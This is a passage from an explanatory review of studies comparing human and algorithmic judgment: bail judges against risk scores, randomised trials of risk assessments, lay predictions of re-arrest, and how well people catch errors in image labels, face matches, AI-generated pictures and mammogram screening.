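Most judges did worse than the algorithm in every version, but this finding requires some extrapolation. If we assume only that the jailed defendants would all have got into trouble, or that none would have, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and made worst-case assumptions about the few remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

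The row for missed court dates is the most relevant to predicting who will appear. Only a fifth of judges did worse than random choice on this measure, so most seem to have had some ability to recognise who would miss court. The main result mostly reflects new arrests, which were about three times as common among released defendants as missed court dates. The researchers also used the new-arrest score throughout, so in this row the algorithm ranked defendants by their risk of a new arrest, even though the outcome was missed court dates. A score designed to predict missed court dates might have outperformed more of the judges.

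Judges might also have had aims other than preventing misconduct, although the law there did not permit any. If they had favoured certain kinds of defendant, their results should have looked better in some groups than in others. But at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group the researchers examined, whether they grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. This check can't cover circumstances such as having children at home, which New York's records also left out.

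### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges lasted, so they were not due only to luck. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If the estimated rate of misconduct in one judge's cases was one percentage point higher than in a colleague's in the earlier half, it was about 0.7 points higher in the later half, on average.

Courts would find it hard to identify the better judges by their backgrounds. Performance had no clear relationship to judges' experience, whether they had a law degree or how often they overrode the score. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and one result that strong could easily occur by chance.

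To investigate why, the researchers divided the judges into those most likely to do worse than the algorithm and the rest. The better group handled about a fifth of the cases. Their defendants' misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, while the other group's was 3.5 points higher. These gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges and to compare them.

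Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts, as Dawes had done with an admissions committee. Following either model would have led to nearly the same misconduct rate. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the other judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges' departures from routine contained useful information (the *C* in the lens-model equation), while the other judges' departures mostly added noise.

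The worse judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address than otherwise similar defendants, and the better judges were about 3 points less likely, although the address was not a strong predictor of misconduct. The worse judges also gave too little weight to violent charges and to warnings from the pretrial services officer, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

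The better judges also chose different conditions of release. For defendants with the same score, they were about 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Angelova and colleagues treat this as a sign that they made better use of what they knew about defendants' needs. But some of these judges may have been better at preventing misconduct than at predicting it. If treatment prevents misconduct, the rate among a judge's defendants falls even if the judge predicted no better than the score.

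Shocking cases also misled some judges. Most judges in the study at some point heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that defendant, and the case was almost no guide to the risk posed by anyone else. Yet over the next four shifts, judges released other defendants 5.4 percentage points less often, and then their release rates returned to normal. Rates fell by 5.6 points among the worse judges and did not fall among the better ones, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.064). They fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for White defendants. Misconduct among the people released did not detectably change.

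Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would lose whatever the better judges add. But a court could not easily allow only those judges to override it. Even with more than three years of records, Angelova and colleagues consider most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify the better ones.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city always had a score, so the study couldn't show how they would have decided without one. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this with the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score whose development was paid for by a philanthropic foundation. The assessment uses age, criminal record and the current charge to rate the risks of missing court and of a new crime from 1 to 6, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. A separate formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either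 cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return without payment.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the score in every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

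The interim data cover 1,891 people, 943 in hearings without the score and 948 in hearings with it. Judges ordered signature bonds for 705 people in each group. Of those, 487 appeared in court in the group without the score and 484 in the group with it.

Nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment still makes it possible to compare the numbers of mistakes. The two groups should have contained about the same number of people who would have appeared in court on a signature bond. Judges with the score gave signature bonds to three fewer of these people, so they must have imposed cash bail needlessly on about three more. Together with the three extra missed court dates, that makes about six more mistakes in roughly 950 hearings, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

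Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed this method and applied it to an updated version of the data, in which 18% of people had missed court, rather than 29% as in the earlier version. The score raised judges' agreement with its recommendation from about 70% of cases to 76%, but the study found no clear change in their error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The paper sometimes refers to one judge and sometimes to several, and it analyses all the decisions together, so its results can't show whether the score helped some judges and hurt others.

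Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the recommendation would have performed without a judge. It would have imposed cash bail on many more people who would have caused no trouble, and its overall error rate for violent crime was clearly higher than the judges'. They report that a large language model also did worse than the judges.

These results may not contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Dane County recommendation called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without the score imposed it in 25%. If a needless bail order counts as much as a missed court date, a stricter policy will usually lead to more mistakes, because most people would not have got into trouble. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County result is therefore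 good evidence that the recommendation was too strict if both mistakes are equally bad, but weaker evidence that judges ranked defendants better than the score did.

The trial's final results were similar to the interim ones. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. They detected no change in missed court dates, new crimes, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness.

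Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have ranked people in Dane County poorly, since those with high scores missed court only somewhat more often than those with low scores. Cash bail may also have had little effect, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If so, even perfect forecasts could have changed the outcome for at most about 5% of people. The trial is disappointing for this score and this decision, but it doesn't show that scores can never help officials. Some child-protection teams in Colorado seem to have benefited from one.

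According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county planned to print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, without waiting for the results. Griffin and colleagues' summary came four years later.

### A recommendation without a new prediction

Judges often receive a recommendation along with the score, and it can affect their decisions even if it tells them nothing new about the defendant's risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured this effect using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated risk.

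Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, who did not get the new recommendation. Some of this increase may have occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some might previously have ignored. To test this, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. She estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, she estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

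She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other recorded risk factors. Any judge could see without a label that they were low-risk, yet the share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for them.

Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it. The results fit this account, but judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought it was what the state wanted, or to save effort.

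Whichever explanation is right, an override rate depends partly on where the designers set the cutoffs between recommendations. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff between recommending release and recommending detention, although people just above and below it posed similar risks. Moving that cutoff could change many decisions without making anyone's predictions more accurate.

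### Judges facing re-election

If judges follow recommendations partly to avoid blame, they should follow them more closely when the public is watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, 2024) tested this by studying bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates changed little.

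This pattern fits Albright's account, because a judge who jails a high-risk defendant avoids the chance that the defendant will commit a well-publicised crime. Needless detentions are less visible to voters, so this kind of scrutiny encourages caution more than accuracy. In their study of overrides, Angelova and colleagues suggest instead giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who got into trouble, so the judges can learn which private information matters. That might help a judge who releases the wrong people, but it would not show which detained defendants could safely have been released.

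## Predicting re-arrest: lay people against risk scores

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges feedback, but this would be slow to test in court because the outcome of a case can take months. In an online experiment, people can learn the outcome seconds after making a forecast. In the best-known experiment of this kind, people with little or no legal training predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. Later experiments showed that this result depended heavily on the details of the task.

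### Twenty people for each defendant

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, about 48% of whom were arrested again within two years. Each already had a score from the COMPAS software. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and gives scores from 1 to 10.

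The 400 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. Each read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences. For each defendant, participants predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, they learned whether they were right and how accurate they had been so far. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right.

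On average, participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that this difference is statistically significant, so COMPAS was slightly better than a typical participant. A majority vote among the 20 people who assessed each defendant was right 67% of the time, and Gizmodo reported that figure as the participants' accuracy. A bail judge usually decides alone, so 62% is the fairer figure to compare with COMPAS.

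Majority voting raised accuracy by only five points. If 21 people each had an independent 62% chance of being right about every defendant, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that participants mostly made the same mistakes. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, looked for useful differences between the participants and COMPAS. The two disagreed about some defendants, but combining them did not significantly improve the predictions.

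The choice of facts in the descriptions helped the participants. Dressel and Farid found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was nearly as accurate as COMPAS. Every description included both facts, so participants did not have to find them among dozens of pages, as a judge might.

Holsinger and colleagues also objected to the feedback, which they thought gave each participant the equivalent of years of experience. Dressel and Farid replied in Scientific American that the people who use such tools have more expertise than their participants. But expertise is a good substitute for feedback only if working in a court teaches people which forecasts were wrong, and judges seldom learn how their forecasts turned out. In Grove's studies, experience made little difference.

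### Rare outcomes and feedback

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and varied the feedback, the base rate and the number of facts. Their 645 participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a prediction of a new arrest. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the Broward County defendants. Its last three columns give the results for COMPAS, for a regression that used the same facts as the participants, and for a rule that always predicts no arrest.

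| Outcome | Base rate | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Regression | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The review *Man and machine* (2026) suggests that the original participants probably did well because of the feedback. The first row gives only weak support for this, because people without feedback were still right 62% of the time. The base rate seems to have mattered more. When about half of the defendants have a new arrest, someone who doesn't know how common arrests are, and so predicts "yes" about half the time, will predict arrest about as often as it happens.

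The second row shows that the same habit leads to many false predictions when the outcome is rare. Among 1,000 defendants, 110 had a new arrest for a violent crime. People without feedback were wrong about 400 of the 1,000. At most 110 of these mistakes could be missed arrests, so participants must have wrongly predicted such an arrest for at least 290 people.

Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. It starts with the odds given by the base rate and multiplies them by how many times as common the evidence is among people with the outcome as among people without it. If a certain criminal record is three times as common among people who are re-arrested as among those who are not, having that record triples the odds of re-arrest.

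- At a base rate of 48%, the odds rise from 0.92 to 2.77, which is a 73% risk.
- At a base rate of 11%, they rise from 0.12 to 0.37, which is a 27% risk.

The right prediction is therefore "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, even though the record is identical. Someone who judges only how closely a defendant resembles a typical offender will say "yes" both times, an error psychologists call base rate neglect. Lin and colleagues told all participants the base rate repeatedly, so participants knew the number but had trouble using it.

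Feedback helped participants, although telling them the base rate had not. As they saw that one defendant after another was not arrested, they became less likely to predict an arrest, and they got 83% of their last ten predictions right. That was still worse than always answering "no", which COMPAS and the regression did not beat either, so percentage correct mainly measured whether a forecaster had learned that violence was rare. Lin and colleagues did not compare how well people with feedback ranked defendants, because participants used the probability scale differently as they learned.

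### More facts

To test the effect of more information, Lin and colleagues used two other groups of offenders, whose files included ratings from a checklist called the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests. Others read about ten further risk factors, such as work, friends and drinking.

With only a few facts about each person, participants ranked people by risk of re-arrest about as well as a regression did. Additional facts improved the regression's ranking but hardly changed the participants'. A regression can give each extra fact a small weight, whereas a person reading a paragraph may notice only one or two striking details.

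The difference matters if an agency can supervise only half of the people on its list. In one group of 1,954 people on probation, 9% later went back to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% for a random half. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%, and the regression's contained 80%. In the other group, which had a base rate of 29%, the figures were closer together, at 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression.

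A courtroom usually resembles the conditions in which people predicted worst. The outcome is uncommon (15.2% of released defendants in New York missed court), the file contains many facts, and the judge may never learn what happened. Prediction may be even harder in court because real files also contain irrelevant details, which these descriptions did not.

Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to record their own estimates of risk and later show them the actual rates. This would probably reduce overestimation, though they expect it to be harder to improve how judges rank defendants by risk. A judge who can override scores and thinks violence is more common than it is will find accurate low scores too low, and may raise them for the wrong people.

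### Seeing the score first

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people who saw a risk score could improve on it. Their 554 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each read descriptions of 25 felony defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw the forecast of a model with an AUC of 0.67.

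Green and Chen rewarded each forecast with one minus its Brier score, so a higher reward means a more accurate forecast. The false positive rate is the share forecast as high risk, with the cut-off at 50%, among defendants who stayed out of trouble.

| Forecasts from | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
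| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped people, but 64% of those who saw it earned less over their 25 defendants than they would have by copying it, and 24% earned more. The score itself was not very good. In the data from which Green and Chen drew the defendants, 29.8% missed court or had a new arrest. If the rate was the same in their sample, answering "30%" every time would have earned about 0.791, more than the average for people who had the score.

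Participants who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be slightly less accurate. Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were also not clearly related to how well it had done on the defendants they saw. Green and Chen conclude that it is unrealistic to expect judges to know when to rely on a score.

The second finding is weaker than it sounds because participants had little to detect. If a defendant's risk is 30%, a forecast of 30% earns 0.91 when nothing goes wrong and 0.51 when something does. Luck alone typically shifts the average of 25 such forecasts by about 0.04. Across some 300 participants, luck would make the risk score's average range from about 0.70 to 0.92, and the actual range was 0.69 to 0.91. So the risk score probably did better for some participants because they happened to get more predictable defendants.

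### Differences by race

Green and Chen measured the score's influence on each defendant's forecast as

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

where *r* is the score's forecast, *c* is the average forecast from people who did not see it, and *t* is the average from people who did. If these are 60%, 40% and 52%, the influence is 0.6, meaning that people moved 60% of the way towards the score.

The score had about the same influence for Black and White defendants when it was lower than people's own estimates, but when it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. Estimated risk increased by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White ones. This small difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.076), although an analysis of individual forecasts gave stronger evidence of a difference.

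People also set their forecasts above the score more often for Black defendants than for White defendants (30% of forecasts against 22%) and below it less often (29% against 37%). Race had no clear effect on these differences once Green and Chen controlled for other factors. Participants tended to raise their forecasts for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already included those facts, so participants were probably counting them twice, as an Allegheny hotline worker might do with an old arrest.

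### What the experiments leave out

The main result probably holds for professionals as well as for Mechanical Turk workers. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which risk tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did, and most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their risk score. But judges may ignore good advice from a score more often than the workers did. Green and Chen mention a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could.

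A written description is also a poor substitute for a hearing, where a judge can ask a question or learn something that nobody wrote down. These experiments tested only how well people combine recorded facts. They gave people no private information, so they could not show whether people recognise a "broken leg", an unusual fact that should override the statistical prediction.

Re-arrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. Someone who commits an undetected crime counts as a success, and an innocent person who is arrested counts as a failure. Dressel and Farid acknowledge that Black people are almost four times as likely as White people to be arrested for drug offences. People who receive feedback based on arrests may therefore learn whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) found that defendants with the same COMPAS score had different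 chances of re-arrest depending on their race. Arrest records alone cannot show how much of that difference comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

### Language models

Mallari and colleagues compared how well language models, conventional models and people predicted reoffending, in a study described by Zhang and Coston (2026) in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* The language models generally did worse, and instructions meant to reduce their bias sometimes had unintended effects.

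*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge of crime could improve forecasts of reoffending. The model's predictions added nothing to what the recorded facts already explained. This was a hard test because even criminal history had little relation to the outcome in those data. More complex methods may add little in any case. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of models that predict reoffending, found an average AUC of 0.74 and similar results for simple regressions and more complex models.

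Language models may be more useful for turning text into data that a formula can use. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used a language model to measure features of written exchanges between people in a low-security correctional facility. The usual records there predicted reoffending poorly, and these measures improved the forecasts.

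## Checking labels, faces and scans: how reliable people are at perceptual errors

In a perceptual error check, a person compares a system's output with something they can see or hear now. For example, they might notice that an image classifier has called a dog a cat. Much of the evidence on how well people name pictures comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used since 2009 to test image classifiers.

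### What people see in a picture

The best-known figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It is the error rate of one person, who labelled 1,500 images, with five guesses at each, after practising on 500. A second person, who had practised on only 100, was wrong on 12.0% of 258 images. Much of the difficulty lay in learning the classes, since someone who can recognise a turtle may not know that ImageNet has five kinds.

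Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, made a more careful comparison with five trained labellers. The original test counts only one label per image as correct, although a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a mug. They accepted any label that correctly described something in the picture, and about 18% of the ImageNet pictures they reviewed had more than one correct label.

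Five of the researchers did the labelling. They practised for about two months, wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart, and could look at 100 example photographs of each class as they worked. Each labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set collected in nearly the same way. They spent a median of 26 seconds per image.

| Images | Five people (lowest to highest) | Best model |
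|---|---|---|
| All, ImageNet | 91.9–97.3% | 95.5% |
| All, ImageNetV2 | 91.1–96.7% | 89.6% |
| Objects only, ImageNet | 97.0–99.1% | 95.0% |
| Objects only, ImageNetV2 | 96.7–99.8% | 89.1% |

A single figure for "human accuracy" leaves out most of this variation. The best model scored in the middle of the human range on ImageNet overall, but all five people did better than it on objects. People had the most trouble with animals, especially the 118 breeds of dog. Of the ten images that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. These were mistakes about breeds and species, so they aren't evidence that people often confuse dogs with cats.

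Two other results are encouraging for oversight. All 72 models that Shankar and colleagues tested mislabelled the same 27 images, but only two of those images were also mislabelled by every person. The labellers also seemed to know when they were unsure. They were right 97.6–99.5% of the time on the ImageNet pictures that they typically labelled within a minute, which made up about three-quarters of the total.

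Classifiers have improved since 2020. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a review of the mistakes that a few top models still made, reports that the largest models had passed 90% on the original test, which accepts only one label. That probably puts them close to or ahead of the best human labellers on the more generous measure. The progress may be smaller than it seems, though. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels and found that recent gains in accuracy were much smaller when measured with them.

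People can often, but not always, recognize a strong classifier's apparent errors. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a study of the remaining errors on ImageNet. Nearly half were valid alternative labels, and human reviewers could readily identify about 40% of the errors made by even the most advanced models.

### Labels that people had already checked

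Choosing a picture's name from a list of 1,000 classes is harder than checking one proposed name. ImageNet provides some evidence on checking. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that its annotators confirmed or rejected a candidate label that a computer had found for each image, rather than classifying the image themselves. They did not know what the other classes were.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that many wrong labels had been missed in a set of 50,000 ImageNet images. They used software to flag 5,440 images whose labels looked doubtful. Five online workers then examined each flagged image and chose the given label, the software's alternative, both or neither. For 2,916 images, about 6% of the whole set, fewer than three of the five workers supported the given label.

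Experts later reviewed a sample that included images the software had not flagged, and found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the true error rate closer to 20%. That figure includes many images whose given label was correct but not the only correct one. If we count only images whose given label was wrong, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 9%. Nobody recorded how many wrong labels the original annotators had rejected, so we can't calculate what share of errors they caught.

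The online workers spent an average of 5 seconds on an image and the experts 67. The workers found fault with 42% of the flagged labels and the experts with 41%, so a quick look was enough to notice that something was wrong. It was less reliable for choosing the right label. The workers accepted the software's alternative for 25% of the images and the experts for only 18%, partly because the workers chose it in cases where the experts thought that neither label fitted.

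Agreement between checkers helped, but even corrections that all five online workers agreed on were occasionally wrong. The experts, working separately, agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion.

### Strangers' faces

People are extremely accurate at matching photographs of faces they know, and are often surprised by how hard it is to match strangers. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney passport office, most of whom had trained in comparing faces. Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students came up one at a time. For each student, the officer's screen showed a photograph of either that student or the classmate who looked most like the student's photograph. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph showed the student.

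The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The real job is harder in some ways. A passport photograph may be years old, while those in the test were only a few days old. A real impostor can also look for somebody similar, whereas the false matches in the test came from a small and varied group of students.

In a second test, officers and a new group of students compared pairs of photographs, many taken years apart. Together they correctly judged 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89% of the pairs that showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but were no more accurate overall. Years of service made no difference to accuracy in either test. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. Some officers scored 100% and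 others below 70%, so choosing staff by ability might help more than the existing training.

Face-recognition software can make the officer's task harder. When someone applies for an Australian passport, the software searches more than a million stored photographs for the closest matches, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name. An officer then looks through the candidates. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), participants saw lists of eight candidates chosen by the software. Half of the lists contained an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or say that it was absent.

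| Group | Number of people | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained members of the public and students | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review candidate lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

An officer who answered "absent" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists, slightly more than the ordinary officers were, but would never have caught a fraud. The software searches a huge database for the faces most like the applicant's, so even the wrong candidates look very similar to the applicant. The real match may be a photograph taken almost ten years earlier.

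The seven examiners did much better. They chose the wrong face less often than the other groups, but were just as likely to say that nobody matched when the applicant was among the faces. Their advantage could come from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability, which the study could not separate.

A system's answer can also mislead people. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants compared pairs of faces, some of them labelled as a match or a mismatch. When the label indicated neither, they were right about 74–88% of the matching pairs and 40–69% of the mismatched pairs. When the label was wrong, they generally did worse. Both faces were on the screen, so automation bias can occur even when people can see all the evidence they need.

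### Errors that hardly ever occur

Half of the photographs in the first passport test were false, and half of the candidate lists contained a match. But in ordinary work, an overseer may check hundreds of outputs before reaching a wrong one. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. They also decided much more quickly that a display contained no tool when tools were rare.

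The difference was larger in a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is unlikely to be the only cause of such high rates.

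People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. One group of researchers tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short runs in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, but this also produced more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and concluded that most of these misses occur because attention drifts (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If so, telling overseers what to look for will not help much, because they already know.

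As a system improves, its errors become rarer, so a person checking it becomes more likely to miss each one that remains.

### Real photographs and generated ones

Telling photographs from AI-generated pictures is also a visual judgment, but results from recent studies conflict on how well people do it.

- Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026. Each judged 20 portraits, and the average score was 85%. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool came from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3, so somebody who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%.
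- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found an average of 54% among 165 people. He had deliberately collected difficult cases, with generated images from Midjourney.
- In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people were right about 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real photographs.
- In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, 161 people looked at everyday scenes. They took 37% of the generated images for human-made ones and 20% of the human-made images for generated ones.

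The choice of images probably explains much of the disagreement. In the third study, the share of people who recognised a generated image ranged from 32% to 99%, depending on the image. A researcher could therefore get an average almost anywhere in that range by choosing easier or harder images. All these results will also date quickly as image generators improve.

People may have some idea of how well they spot these errors. Kim and Kim found that more confident participants tended to be more accurate. In Green and Chen's experiment on re-arrest, however, more confident forecasters were slightly less accurate. Training can help a little. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites an experiment in which people's accuracy at judging faces rose from 48% to 59% after they saw examples of the flaws that image generators leave.

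People can see that the label "cat" is wrong for a picture of a dog, but a picture may contain no sign of where it came from. A garbled detail can reveal that an image is generated, but nothing visible in a real photograph proves that it is real. This helps explain why people had almost no trouble identifying a few of the generated images, while no real photograph was recognised as real by more than 92% of people.

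### Two radiologists, or one and a program

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the latest results of MASAI, a randomised trial of software-supported mammogram reading with 105,934 women in Sweden's national breast screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

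The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily be chance. The headline of AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* therefore overstates the evidence. The trial did show that the new method was not meaningfully worse, which was its aim.

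There is better evidence that the program helped radiologists find cancers at screening. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was higher with the program than in the control group (*p* = 0.031), for which Epocrates gives a figure of 73.8%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got an all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that, in earlier analyses of the trial, the program reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29% without more false positives.

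MASAI compared two ways of organising the work, so its results do not show how often radiologists caught the program's mistakes. The gain could have come from the areas the program highlighted or from how it divided up the mammograms. Only about 0.5–1% of screening mammograms show cancer, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The program sent the riskiest mammograms to two readers, so cancer was more common in the set they read. Radiologists may have read low-scoring mammograms less carefully, but if they did, it did not cause a clear increase in interval cancers overall.

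### Four conditions for a checkable error

These results suggest that errors are easier to check under four conditions. The truth must already exist, so that there is something to compare the output with. The checker must be able to see the evidence directly, which is possible when judging whether a picture shows a dog but often not when judging where the picture came from. Several people who look independently should reach the same answer, which gives some protection against one person's mistake. Feedback should come quickly enough for the checker to learn from it, which seldom happens for passport officers.

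The table applies these conditions to the tasks covered so far. The entries are judgments based on the studies, not measurements.

| What the person checks | Truth exists now | Evidence is visible | Checkers can agree | Feedback is quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breed of dog | Yes | Partly | Partly | Sometimes |
| Stranger's face against a photograph | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
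| Real or generated picture | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Cancer on a mammogram | Usually | Partly | Partly | Only if the woman has further tests |
| Broken ankle | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, with an X-ray |
| Wrong input to a child's risk score | Yes | Yes, in the records | Yes | Yes, if somebody looks |
| Whether a child is in danger now | Yes | Little, by telephone | Partly | Slow, and only if someone investigates |
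| Later removal of a child from home | No | No | Only on a forecast | Months or years |
| A student's grades or graduation | No | No | Only on a forecast | Months or years |
| A defendant's appearance in court | No | No | Only on a forecast | Weeks or months, and none if jailed |
| A new arrest | No | No | Only on a forecast | Up to two years |

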